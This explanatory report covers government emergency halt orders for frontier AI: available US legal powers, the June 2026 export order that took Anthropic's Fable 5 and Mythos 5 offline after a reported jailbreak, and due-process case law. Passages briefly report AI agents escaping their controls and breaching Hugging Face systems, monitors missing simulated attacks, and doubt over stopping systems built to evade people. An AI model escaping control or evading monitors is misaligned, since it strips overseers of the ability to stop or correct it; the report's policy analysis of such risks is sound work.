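# Emergency halt orders for AI training and deployment without a prior hearing

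## What an emergency halt order is and why it is disputed

An emergency halt order is a binding government order to stop or restrict an AI system's training, internal use or deployment that takes effect before the developer has had a hearing. The developer can contest the order but must obey it in the meantime. Most proposals concern frontier models, the general-purpose AI models that are among the most capable of their time. Bills usually identify them by the computing power or money used to train them. Such orders are a form of summary action, a much older legal category in which officials take or restrict property or liberty first and offer a hearing later, as when an inspector seizes spoiled meat on the spot.

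A fine punishes a breach after the fact, and a company can usually keep its product running while it disputes the fine. A halt order is based on danger and may not allege a breach, and the company loses the use of its system immediately. Suspending a licence after a hearing can also shut a system down, but the company sees the evidence and answers it first. Federal law does not require AI developers to hold a licence, however, so there is none to suspend. The executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026 expressly rejected mandatory licensing, according to the law firm Akin Gump's briefing *Trump Administration and House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives*.

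Companies also stop their own systems. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* describes OpenAI's procedure for agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks on their own. When monitoring software flags an agent, the staff on duty must pause it unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI is free to stop an agent on so little evidence because it owns the system and can restart it whenever it chooses. A government that stopped somebody else's system on an unexplained alarm would have to defend the decision in court.

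### What there is to stop

The FRONTIER Act, a bill pending in Congress, treats development, deployment and internal use as separate activities that an order may suspend, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). The separation makes practical sense because stopping each one takes different steps.

A training run is the computing process that creates or substantially changes a model by adjusting its weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds. For a frontier model, the run occupies thousands of chips for weeks or months. Chips fail often at that scale, so engineers regularly save checkpoints, which are copies of the weights and whatever else the run needs to resume. A halt therefore need not destroy the work. The developer can save a last checkpoint, stop the job and later resume from there, losing time and the cost of idle hardware.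 But a checkpoint is itself a working model, so an order that stops the run without addressing the saved copies leaves the developer free to use whatever the training has produced so far.

Internal use is the developer's own use of a model, released or not, such as writing code or running experiments. To stop it, the company has to revoke staff credentials, end running agent jobs and shut down the servers that run the model. Axios points out that no single switch can do this, because powerful systems run across many machines. A company can also stop only part of the use. The software company MuleSoft, for example, sells a tool that can halt one request, one session, one agent or a whole company account by blocking the credentials an agent needs. Of the three kinds of halt, a halt on internal use is the hardest to check from outside, because customers can't tell whether that use has stopped.

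Deployment means making a model available to people outside the developer. Most frontier models reach customers through an API, which lets a customer's software send requests to the developer's servers and receive answers, while the model's weights stay on those servers. Closing the API is quick, and anyone with an account can confirm it by sending a request. It also breaks every product that customers have built on the model, so much of the immediate harm falls on people who are not accused of any wrongdoing.

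All this assumes that the developer controls the copies, which is no longer true once it publishes the model's weights. Anyone who downloads the weights can duplicate them, run them on private machines and retrain them to remove the safeguards, all without using the developer's servers. A halt order can make the developer take down its download page and perhaps reach a few hosting sites, but it cannot remove copies people have already downloaded. US export rules have a similar gap. *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2024) explains that these rules generally do not cover software "made available to the public without restrictions upon its further dissemination". An order to halt an open release is therefore useful only before publication.

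An emergency halt order also assumes that the developer can obey it. Axios reports that researchers do not yet know whether people could stop a system designed to evade them. California's S.B. 1047 would have required developers to be able to carry out a full shutdown, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. The newer frontier AI bills in California, Illinois, Michigan and New York all omit that requirement, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, another think tank, suggested AI chips that run only with valid authorisation, so that withdrawing it would cut off computing power without the developer's cooperation. Axios notes that versions of this technology exist but would need better protection against determined attempts to get round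 it.

### Notice, hearing and proof

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids the federal government to deprive anyone of life, liberty or property without due process of law, and the Fourteenth Amendment applies the same rule to the states. At its core, due process means notice and a hearing. The government must tell people what it intends to do to them and why, and let them answer before an impartial decision-maker. The hearing can range from a trial with witnesses to little more than an exchange of written arguments. Due process also protects companies, and an AI developer's contracts, hardware and unpublished weights are the kinds of property it covers.

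Ordinarily, the government must hold a hearing before it acts, because an error caught at that stage costs the company little more than legal fees. If the hearing comes later, a mistaken order can be lifted, but the company cannot recover the weeks it lost while the order was in force. Courts still accept later hearings in real emergencies, and much of the dispute over AI is about what should count as an emergency.

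How strong the government's evidence must be is a separate matter from when the hearing takes place. American law has a ladder of standards, and these are the rungs that matter most here:

| Standard | What the evidence must establish | Typical use |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable suspicion | Specific facts that point to wrongdoing, more than a hunch | A brief police stop |
| Probable cause | A fair probability | An arrest or a search warrant |
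| Preponderance of the evidence | More likely true than not | Most civil lawsuits |
| Clear and convincing evidence | Highly probable | Committing a person to a psychiatric hospital against their will |

Proof beyond reasonable doubt, the standard for criminal convictions, is stricter than all of these. Judges who review an agency's decision often apply a different test, called substantial evidence. The agency meets it if a reasonable person could have reached the same conclusion from the record, even if the judge would have decided differently.

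How easily a government can issue an emergency halt order depends on both the trigger, which is the set of facts that must exist before an order may issue, and the evidentiary threshold, which is how strongly the government must prove those facts. A statute that requires clear and convincing evidence of only a one-in-a-hundred chance of disaster sounds stricter than one that requires reasonable suspicion of an attack already under way, but it might well permit more orders.

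### The dispute

The argument for ordering a halt before a hearing is that some of the feared harms, especially a cyberattack, could happen within hours, while a hearing takes weeks even when everyone hurries. Officials have to write out their case, the company has to read it and find experts, and the person deciding has to learn enough about the model to judge between them. In 2026 OpenAI agents escaped their intended controls and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to Axios, OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. A day's warning would leave enough time to shut a system down, but not to hold a hearing first.

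That is also little time for a government to act. The alarm in that example would have gone off inside OpenAI, where staff could have responded well before any official heard of the problem. A government's power to order a halt adds most when the company stays silent about a problem or decides to continue despite the same evidence.

Supporters can also point out that a developer can restart a wrongly halted training run from its checkpoint, while nobody can undo a successful attack on a hospital network. This difference is real but smaller than it seems, because a halt can also do lasting damage. Customers who lose a service for a month may switch to a competitor permanently, and a small developer may run out of money before its hearing.

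Officials would also be acting on evidence from unreliable monitoring. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, tested its automated monitoring against 40 simulated attacks in ten trials. Axios reports that 20 of the attacks escaped detection in every trial and only eight were caught every time, so the other 12 were caught in some trials and missed in others. These figures don't measure how often such a monitor would flag an innocent model, but they suggest that a single result, whether an alarm or no alarm, is weak grounds for such a major decision.

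Another worry is that officials will use the power for ends other than safety. In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute for directing industry, against Anthropic. The company was refusing to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance, and Hegseth gave it until the end of the week. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, observed that Hegseth did not need to win in court, because a credible threat might be enough to change the company's behaviour. Hegseth wanted to force a company to supply a model, which is the reverse of a halt, but an official with any broad and untested emergency power can bargain with it in the same way, without issuing an order that a judge could review.

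Few participants hold either position in its pure form. *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (EIN Presswire, 2026) reports that Anthropic, after receiving a government order in June 2026, said the government should be able to block unsafe deployments under a statutory process that is transparent, fair and grounded in technical facts. Anthropic thus accepts that the government should have this power, and the remaining dispute is over what should trigger an order, what proof it should require and how quickly it should be reviewed.

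### Powers available in December 2026

Federal officials who wanted to halt a model today would have to use a power that Congress created for another purpose. Bullock and colleagues surveyed the possible powers in 2024, and four of them are relevant here.

Export controls are the most readily available power. The Commerce Department can require a licence before a company sends listed goods, software or data abroad, and the rules define "export" broadly enough to include showing a controlled item to a foreign national inside the United States. The department can impose such a requirement on a single company at once by sending an "is informed" letter, without the public notice and comment that a new rule normally needs. The chip maker Nvidia received one on 26 August 2022 that covered sales of certain chips to China and Russia and took effect immediately. On 12 June 2026 the department sent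 one to Anthropic about its Mythos and Fable models, a step that Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls unprecedented. The power concerns only foreign countries and foreign persons, so a training run in Texas with an all-American staff involves no export. The department also has a rule against "supporting" certain weapons programmes and foreign military intelligence, with a very wide definition of support, but using it against a domestic training run would be hard to justify.

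The Defense Production Act has no such foreign element. Its Title I lets the president put government contracts ahead of others, compel companies to accept contracts and "allocate materials, services, and facilities" for national defence. Bullock and colleagues describe how the government could use these powers to restrain AI developers. It could reserve scarce chips for developers that meet its safety conditions, or order a developer that fails them to put other work ahead of the dangerous model. They consider such a use unlikely and unprecedented. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, describes the allocation power as largely untested and says courts distrust agencies that find vast authority in ambiguous wording. A company that received an order under the act would probably comply under protest and ask a judge for a temporary restraining order, which courts can sometimes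 grant within days.

The act may also be about to lapse. Most of its powers have an expiry date, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026*, which describes a bill that would extend them by five years. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), part of the draft stopgap funding law, moved that date from 30 September to 11 December 2026. The stopgap became law in early September, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. If the final text kept the clause, the powers end on 11 December unless Congress renews them. Trapnell's *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* (2026) reported on 30 November that lawmakers had not yet passed another stopgap.

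The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets the president, after declaring a national emergency, "investigate, regulate, or prohibit" transactions that involve a foreign country or national. The threat must come in substantial part from abroad, so the act fits a foreign customer or hacker better than a model that misbehaves on its own in an American data centre. The act also exempts "informational materials", and Bullock and colleagues find it unclear whether this exemption covers model weights. The Supreme Court has since struck down the core of the Trump administration's tariffs under the act, which makes relying on a broad reading of it riskier.

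Section 606(c) of the Communications Act of 1934 comes closest to an off switch. It authorises the government to seize or shut down electronic "devices" in a national emergency, a word that may include computers and servers. Bullock and colleagues consider its use unlikely.

Export controls and economic sanctions, the better-tested of these powers, thus reach foreign access to a model but do little to restrict training or internal use at home. The scope of the two powers that might reach a domestic training run is the most in doubt. Two bills introduced in July 2026 would replace this improvised use of existing powers with a dedicated one. The FRONTIER Act would give it to the Secretary of Commerce, and the AI Kill Switch Act would give it to the Department of Homeland Security, according to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (Office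 of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). Neither appears to have become law. LegiScan's tracking page, *FRONTIER Act* (2026), listed no action on that bill after its referral to committee on 23 July. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported on 17 September that none of the AI bills cleared by committee over the summer had reached the House floor, and no report of a vote on either halt power has followed.

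## The 2026 order that took Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), both run on the same underlying model but have different safeguards. Fable 5 was the public version, with filters that blocked potentially harmful cybersecurity requests. Mythos 5 had fewer restrictions and went only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive cybersecurity. Anthropic says Mythos 5 can find and exploit software weaknesses more effectively than any other model. Fable 5's filters were therefore meant to stop the public from using abilities that the underlying model still had.

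A jailbreak is a technique for getting past such safeguards. A narrow jailbreak unlocks one behaviour, while a universal one unlocks a whole class of forbidden help. Before the release, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers spent thousands of hours looking for jailbreaks, and none found a universal one, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic told officials the release date several times and heard no objection, according to a source close to the company cited in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

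Relations between the administration and Anthropic were already poor, however. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that the administration had threatened the company with export controls about two weeks earlier. The White House said it had learned that an entity abroad with direct ties to the Chinese Communist Party had access to Mythos.

### From a phone call to a shutdown

On the evening of Thursday 11 June, Amazon called administration officials and shared a report describing how its researchers had bypassed Fable's safeguards. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios.

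The two sides describe Friday differently. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" without giving further details. Chief executive Dario Amodei and his colleagues argued their case by telephone without success. The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., less than a day after Amazon's call, and by about 10 p.m. users had lost access to Fable.

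Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, anywhere, including the United States. Americans could legally have continued to use both. But the order took effect at once, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everybody. Its older models stayed available.

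Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that officials wanted this result and knew Anthropic had no other way to comply. That afternoon's events support this reading, since officials had asked Anthropic to pull the models altogether before they turned to foreign access. One official also told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own national security systems, perhaps within a few weeks.

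### Eighteen days of negotiation

Anthropic's technical staff went to Washington that weekend and met officials at the Commerce Department on Monday 15 June. It was unclear what they had to do to get the restriction lifted. David Sacks, a Trump adviser and former White House AI czar, said the administration wanted it lifted once Anthropic had fixed the jailbreak, according to Tom's Hardware. But the official who spoke to Axios had tied the model's return to the government's own defences, which Anthropic had little control over.

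Lutnick relaxed the order in a second letter on 26 June. Mayer Brown explains that he dropped the licence requirement for Mythos 5 for certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign staff. Fable 5 remained blocked. The less protected version became available again first, which makes sense if officials cared mainly about who was using the model. On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, and Anthropic began restoring Fable 5 to users worldwide on 1 July.

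Part of the reason was a new filter Anthropic trained, which blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. Researchers from the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the filter. Anthropic acknowledges that it also interrupts harmless coding work more often than the old one did.

The other part was a set of promises by Anthropic. According to Baran (2026), in *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Lutnick's withdrawal letter cited the company's commitments to detect and report security risks, disclose malicious activity involving the two models, and work with the government on how it releases current and future models. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if Anthropic broke these commitments or circumstances changed. The FRONTIER Act's exclusivity clause would bar the government from reimposing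 it.

Anthropic also offered the government early access to its most capable models, staff to help government testers, and significant computing power. It had been cooperating with those testers for nearly two years, so some of this extended existing work. Even so, a dispute about one flaw in one product ended with promises about future products. An order with no fixed end gives officials this leverage because the company loses business every day it holds out.

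### How an export rule stopped a domestic service

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 is the Commerce Department's main authority over exports of civilian technology that also has military uses. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security applies the act through the Export Administration Regulations. The bureau usually controls a product by placing it in a public category, so that all exporters can see whether they need a licence.

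An "is informed" letter bypasses that process, and the bureau keeps it confidential. Chip makers have received such letters fairly regularly, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. They concerned particular customers in China that might have been involved in developing weapons of mass destruction, and they often came before a public rule. Lutnick's letter to Anthropic, by contrast, covered every foreign national in the world.

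He cited two legal grounds. The first is a provision of the 2018 act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. According to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), an export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this provision before. The second ground is a regulation that allows "is informed" letters when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

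Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported hacking abilities gave the department some factual basis for finding such a risk. But the firm knows of no precedent for using that finding to restrict every foreign person regardless of country. A rule about Russian military intelligence does not readily justify denying access to Canadian civilians, for example.

The letter applied to people inside the United States through the concept of a deemed export, the regulations' term for releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person on American soil. Foreign persons include engineers on temporary visas but not permanent residents, so the order covered some of Anthropic's own staff. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, points out that a control on foreign employees could exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

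It is unsettled whether using a model remotely is an export. Sending a model's weights to a server in another country would be the easiest case for the department, but Fable's customers receive only answers to their prompts, never the weights. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the bureau said that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred, and Mayer Brown notes that the opinions are still on the bureau's website. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote access. The House would have had little reason to pass it if the department already had that power.

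The government has two possible replies. One relies on distillation, in which someone asks a model a huge number of questions and trains another model on the answers. If users can extract a model's abilities this way, giving them access may amount to releasing the technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* compares this with the bureau's treatment of ordinary software. Engineers can laboriously reconstruct source code from object code, the form a computer runs, yet the regulations exclude object code from deemed exports. The essay questions why distillation should be treated more strictly.

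The other reply, which Rozenshtein raises, is that individual answers might count as "technology." The regulations define that term to include information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, which could cover an answer that helps somebody build a cyberweapon. This argument avoids the difficulty over access because the user receives the answer. But Lutnick's letter controlled the models and did not mention particular outputs. The theory also justifies a ban on all foreign use only if Fable's filters cannot block the dangerous answers, and the government and Anthropic disagreed about whether they could.

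### Two accounts of the same flaw

According to Sacks, a "highly credible trusted partner" of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated the jailbreak. He said the administration asked Amodei to fix it or withdraw the model, and officials reluctantly imposed the control after Amodei refused. Rozenshtein quotes Sacks as saying that the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that none of this would have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the flaw or pause access instead of dismissing it as isolated.

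Officials may have had another reason for the order. *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites a person familiar with the matter who said the White House suspected that a China-linked group had accessed Mythos. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) adds that the basis for this suspicion was unclear, and that Anthropic said the White House had not raised Chinese access in their conversations.

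Anthropic described the jailbreak as narrow. On the night of the order, it said the government had given it only verbal evidence. The company had seen a demonstration that found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, and it said other public models could find them without a jailbreak. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's invitation. She told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report's contents. In her view, the researchers had asked the sort of questions that people defending a system need to ask.

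Anthropic's fuller account on 30 June added that in one case Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability, which makes the government's alarm easier to understand. Anthropic then gave the same task to other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 and its own much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, and all of them could produce the same demonstration.

This is the best public evidence on whether the jailbreak gave attackers anything new. It favours Anthropic, but it also comes from Anthropic, which has the most to gain from that answer. The government could have rebutted it with its own tests but has published none. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. Asked whether his bureau had done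 its own analysis, he said the assessment was the job of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. According to Anthropic, researchers at that centre tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

Anthropic's comparison does not address the government's reasonable worry that somebody else might soon find a worse jailbreak. Amazon had found a way past the filters within about two days of the release, despite thousands of hours of earlier testing, and Anthropic itself expects that people will eventually find universal jailbreaks. But supporting that worry requires evidence of how hard the next jailbreak would be to find, and Amazon's report could provide only a little. The same worry applies to every capable model, and Anthropic said that a standard this low would "essentially halt all new model deployments" in the industry.

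The claim that Amodei refused to act is harder to assess. Raffi Krikorian, the chief technology officer of the browser maker Mozilla, doubts that anyone outside can judge it. In *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, he contrasts Sacks's account with Anthropic's and concludes that they cannot both be true. The two accounts may conflict less than he thinks. Amodei could have refused to withdraw the model because he considered the flaw minor. The important disagreement would then be over how much officials showed him before they demanded a decision, and the public has no record of the calls.

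### What the order left out

On 18 June four members of the House, two from each party, sent Lutnick twelve questions about the order. The Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026) contains the full list, which also suggests what a halt order might be expected to include. The members asked for the factual basis of the military intelligence finding, the technical evaluations behind it and the criteria for lifting the restriction, and asked who in the administration would decide.

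In his letter, Lutnick named a legal category of danger but did not give the facts that placed Fable in it. The letter was not public until Bloomberg published it on 16 June. The department also had not set a standard that other developers could use to tell whether their models were at risk. An official told Axios that other models fell below the bar set by Mythos, and that any model at or above it would have to go through the administration before release. No published rule explained how to measure a model against that bar.

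Anthropic had no hearing. The telephone calls gave Amodei a chance to argue, which some targets of summary action don't get, but they gave him neither a written case to answer nor an impartial decision-maker. Under the letter, the formal remedy was to apply for a licence from the same department that had issued the order. Going to court was also difficult because the Export Control Reform Act exempts decisions under it from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, the statute companies normally use to challenge federal agencies. A challenger therefore has to argue that the department exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution.

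The order had no expiry date. The licence requirement applied "until further notice", according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), and Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties for disobedience. Officials could leave the order in place without doing anything, whereas an automatic expiry would have required the department to justify it again by a certain day.

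Kessler confirmed in July that the order had not gone through interagency review and said that none was required because, unlike licence applications, "is informed" letters do not need sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments. That explanation does not cover the act's provision for emerging technologies, which Lutnick had also relied on. The four House members had asked whether he complied with the interagency and public notice process attached to that provision.

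### What the shutdown cost

Customers had Fable for three days before losing it for about 18. Anthropic described it as a model deployed to hundreds of millions of people, but few are likely to have come to depend on it in three days, and they could go back to the company's older models. But Legion LegalTech, an American start-up with employees in Canada, sued the government on 23 June, calling Fable "integral to building and operating its platform" in a complaint quoted in MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026). Legion argued that the order exceeded the government's statutory powers. Lutnick withdrew the controls a week later, which allowed the government to argue that the court had nothing left to decide. Legion could reply that he reserved the right to reimpose them.

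Security teams also lost a tool. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter on 14 June asking the administration to lift the restrictions. Krikorian cites Mozilla, which fixed 271 bugs in a single release of its Firefox browser after Mythos Preview, an earlier model, had found them. By late May, Anthropic had disclosed 1,596 flaws across 281 open-source projects, of which developers had patched 97. These figures show how such a model can help defenders, but not how much the shutdown harmed them. The low number of patches suggests that projects often lacked people to fix the flaws already found. If so, 18 days without new discoveries may have done limited harm.

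The available figures for Anthropic are forecasts. The company had confidentially filed to sell shares to the public a few weeks before the order, when its latest valuation exceeded $900 billion. In the pessimistic case of FutureSearch, a forecasting company, Anthropic would be worth about $627 billion after 90 days with the ban in place and about $720 billion once the government had lifted it. The central estimate stayed near $1.1 trillion. FutureSearch concluded that lifting the ban reversed between half and three-quarters of the damage to the pessimistic case. The rest remained because investors now knew that another ban was possible.

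Foreign politicians drew a similar lesson. Al Carns, a British member of parliament, said that hospitals, companies and researchers in Britain had been using Fable when it went offline. Nolan reports that Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, compared AI to electricity and warned that whoever controls such infrastructure can unplug it.

### Critics, defenders and Amodei's proposal

The security experts who signed the open letter, led by Alex Stamos, thought the evidence could not justify any halt. They argued that comparable abilities already existed elsewhere, so the order deprived defenders of the models without removing the risk. Other critics objected mainly to the procedure. Transformer accepts that truly dangerous models probably need government oversight, but calls the order the worst version of a licensing regime because it was arbitrary and came after the release. Krikorian,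 who believes the danger is real, wants a stated threshold, written reasons, a way to contest the decision and an independent check on it.

Suspicion about the government's motives made the missing reasons more damaging. Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon in court over its designation as a supply chain risk, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the export order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to drop the company. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, said he could not tell whether the order was a legal attack on Anthropic or extreme hawkishness about national security. He also called it baffling from an administration that had been loosening controls on chip sales to China, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*. Sacks denied any link to the Pentagon dispute, but a published technical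 finding would have been far more convincing.

The order's defenders stressed that officials had tried persuasion first and had few other tools. President Trump's executive order of 2 June had set up only a voluntary arrangement, under which developers could give the government access to a model up to 30 days before release. If officials sincerely believed that a dangerous model was already available to the public, they could act quickly under export law. Rozenshtein criticizes the process but finds the legal framework at least plausible on its face.

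Kessler went further and treated the episode as a useful warning. Asked in July how the government could get the next developer to come forward voluntarily, he said companies now knew that his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". There are signs that the warning worked. On 26 June OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models first to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government, which it said it did at the government's request. But Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, fears that AI companies will tell the government less about their models if the information can lead to an order like this one.

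On 10 June, two days before the letter arrived, Amodei had himself proposed in an essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, that the government should be able to "block or deter deployment" of a model if mandatory testing by qualified outsiders showed that it presented unacceptable risks. The tests would cover four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could speed up the other three. He also asked for protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. Yann LeCun, formerly the head of AI research at Meta, wrote that "one reaps what one sows" and blamed the order on what he called Amodei's fear-mongering.

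Amodei's proposal would let the government act only after an outside assessor found an unacceptable risk. Amazon did not fill that role, since it was an Anthropic investor and supplier reporting a flaw it had found itself, and the government has not published an assessment by anyone else. But requiring an assessment, like requiring a hearing, would delay the government's response even if attackers were already using a serious jailbreak.

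## Chicago's frozen poultry and the US case law on acting before a hearing

American courts have argued about that kind of delay for more than a century, mostly in disputes over food, medicine, mines and banks. An early landmark is the U.S. Supreme Court's *North American Cold Storage Co. v. City of Chicago* (1908), which the Court was still citing 80 years later.

The company ran a warehouse that held about $2 million worth of other people's goods. On 2 October 1906, city health officials demanded 47 barrels of poultry to destroy, saying it had gone bad. A city ordinance required inspectors to seize and destroy rotten food as soon as they found it, and did not provide for notice or a hearing. When the company refused, the officials shut the whole warehouse. They let nothing in or out and threatened to arrest anyone who tried to move goods before the company gave up the barrels.

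The company said the poultry was wholesome and would keep for three months in cold storage, leaving plenty of time for a hearing. It also argued that a later lawsuit would be worthless, because destroying the poultry would destroy the only proof that it had been good.

The Supreme Court ruled for the city for two reasons. Guarding the barrels until a hearing ended would cost money and might not work, and legislators have wide discretion to decide whether unfit food is enough of an emergency to do without a prior hearing. The owner could get a hearing afterward by suing the inspectors for damages. The inspectors' opinion did not bind the owner, and they would lose unless they persuaded a jury that the food had been unfit to eat. This partly answers the worry about lost evidence, since the inspectors who destroyed the proof would be the ones who needed it. The Court cited a Massachusetts case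 about officials who had killed a horse because they thought it had glanders, a contagious disease. The Massachusetts judges had said that such officials may have to "proceed at their peril".

No judge in the case decided whether the poultry was rotten, because the city had argued that the suit should fail even if the company's account of the facts was true. The Court also did not approve the closure of the warehouse, the part of the case that looks most like a modern halt order. It said the closure seemed "arbitrary and wholly indefensible", but the company's lawyers had set the point aside to get a ruling on the ordinance.

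### How much proof officials need first

Rotten food can kill people, but the U.S. Supreme Court has also allowed officials to act without a prior hearing against a product that nobody called dangerous. The product in *Ewing v. Mytinger & Casselberry* (1950) was Nutrilite, a food supplement made from alfalfa, watercress, parsley, vitamins and minerals. Its salesmen used a booklet, *How to Get Well and Stay Well*, and an early version said that Nutrilite had cured or greatly helped ailments from hay fever to deafness.

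Federal law normally allowed the government only one seizure suit at a time over a misleading label. The government could bring more if officials had probable cause to believe that the label was fraudulent or would harm buyers by misleading them, and they could decide this without a hearing. The company revised the booklet several times, but officials objected to each new version. The government made eleven seizures between September and December 1948.

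The Court compared the officials' finding to a grand jury's indictment, which can also do great harm before any trial. It said that a hearing "at some stage" is enough where only property is at stake, even though multiple seizures can damage a business irreparably. It also held that the company could not ask a separate court to review the finding of probable cause and stop the seizures in the meantime. Justice Robert Jackson dissented, pointing to two trial court findings that the majority did not address. The trial court had found an intention to harass the company and injure its business before it could defend itself, and it had found no emergency, since officials had known about the product for years.

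*Ewing* is the most useful precedent for a government that wants to halt a model on modest evidence. But the officials who found probable cause could not seize anything by themselves. The Attorney General had to agree and bring a court case, which put the dispute before a judge. The June 2026 export order included no such step, so Anthropic would have had to start any lawsuit over it.

The U.S. Supreme Court set out a more general method in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). Eldridge had received federal disability benefits since 1968, originally for chronic anxiety and back strain. In 1972 officials concluded from medical reports that he was no longer disabled. They wrote to him with their reasons, he replied in writing, and they stopped the payments. He could get a full hearing only afterwards, and people in his position typically waited more than a year for the final decision.

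To decide whether that was fair, the Court weighed three things, now known as the *Mathews* balance:

- the private interest that the official act affects;
- the risk that the existing procedure will produce a mistake, and how far extra safeguards would reduce that risk;
- the government's interest, including the money and work that the extra safeguards would require.

Roughly, the government owes someone a prior hearing when the mistakes it would prevent matter more than the cost and delay of holding it. Eldridge lost under this test because he would receive the missed payments if he later won, and the Court thought he was less likely than a welfare recipient to be left with nothing to live on. His case also depended on doctors' reports and test results, which a live hearing would do little to clarify.

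The parties disagreed about how often officials made mistakes. The reversal rate ranged from 3.3% to 58.6%, depending on which decisions were counted. The high figure covered only people who had pursued an appeal to a late stage, while the low one measured late reversals against all terminations. Reversal rates for AI halt orders would also need careful interpretation, because companies would be most likely to appeal the weakest orders.

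The procedure the Court approved included advance warning, and it gave Eldridge a good deal more protection than Anthropic received. He knew the reasons, his representative could read the whole file, and he could answer before he lost anything.

The science was more open to dispute in *Barry v. Barchi* (1979). After a harness race in New York, a urine test showed a drug in a horse's system. State rules presumed that the trainer, John Barchi, had either given the horse the drug or failed to guard it. He denied any involvement, and two lie-detector tests supported him, but a racing official suspended his licence for 15 days. The U.S. Supreme Court held that the state could suspend him before a hearing because it had probable cause. At that stage, the state could rely on its expert's word about the test, "although untested and not beyond error", and resolve any conflict in the evidence later.

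### How soon the later hearing must come

Barchi still won, because New York law set no date for the later hearing. The racing board could take another 30 days after the hearing to decide, and the suspension stayed in force throughout. A trainer could therefore easily serve all 15 days before the state had to prove anything. The Court saw little or no public interest in such a delay and found the suspension unconstitutional.

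The export order kept Fable offline slightly longer than Barchi's 15-day suspension and also set no date for a hearing. Barchi's argument would therefore fit Anthropic's case fairly well, although judges might give the government more time to address a claimed threat to national security than a threat to honest racing.

Congress had been more careful when it regulated surface mines. In 1972 a dam holding back coal waste collapsed near Buffalo Creek, West Virginia, and the flood killed 124 people and left 4,000 homeless. A 1977 statute then required federal officials to stop a mine immediately if an inspection found a violation that put the public in immediate danger or threatened serious environmental harm. A trial judge blocked this power as too subjective. One company had successfully appealed three such orders but had suffered significant losses.

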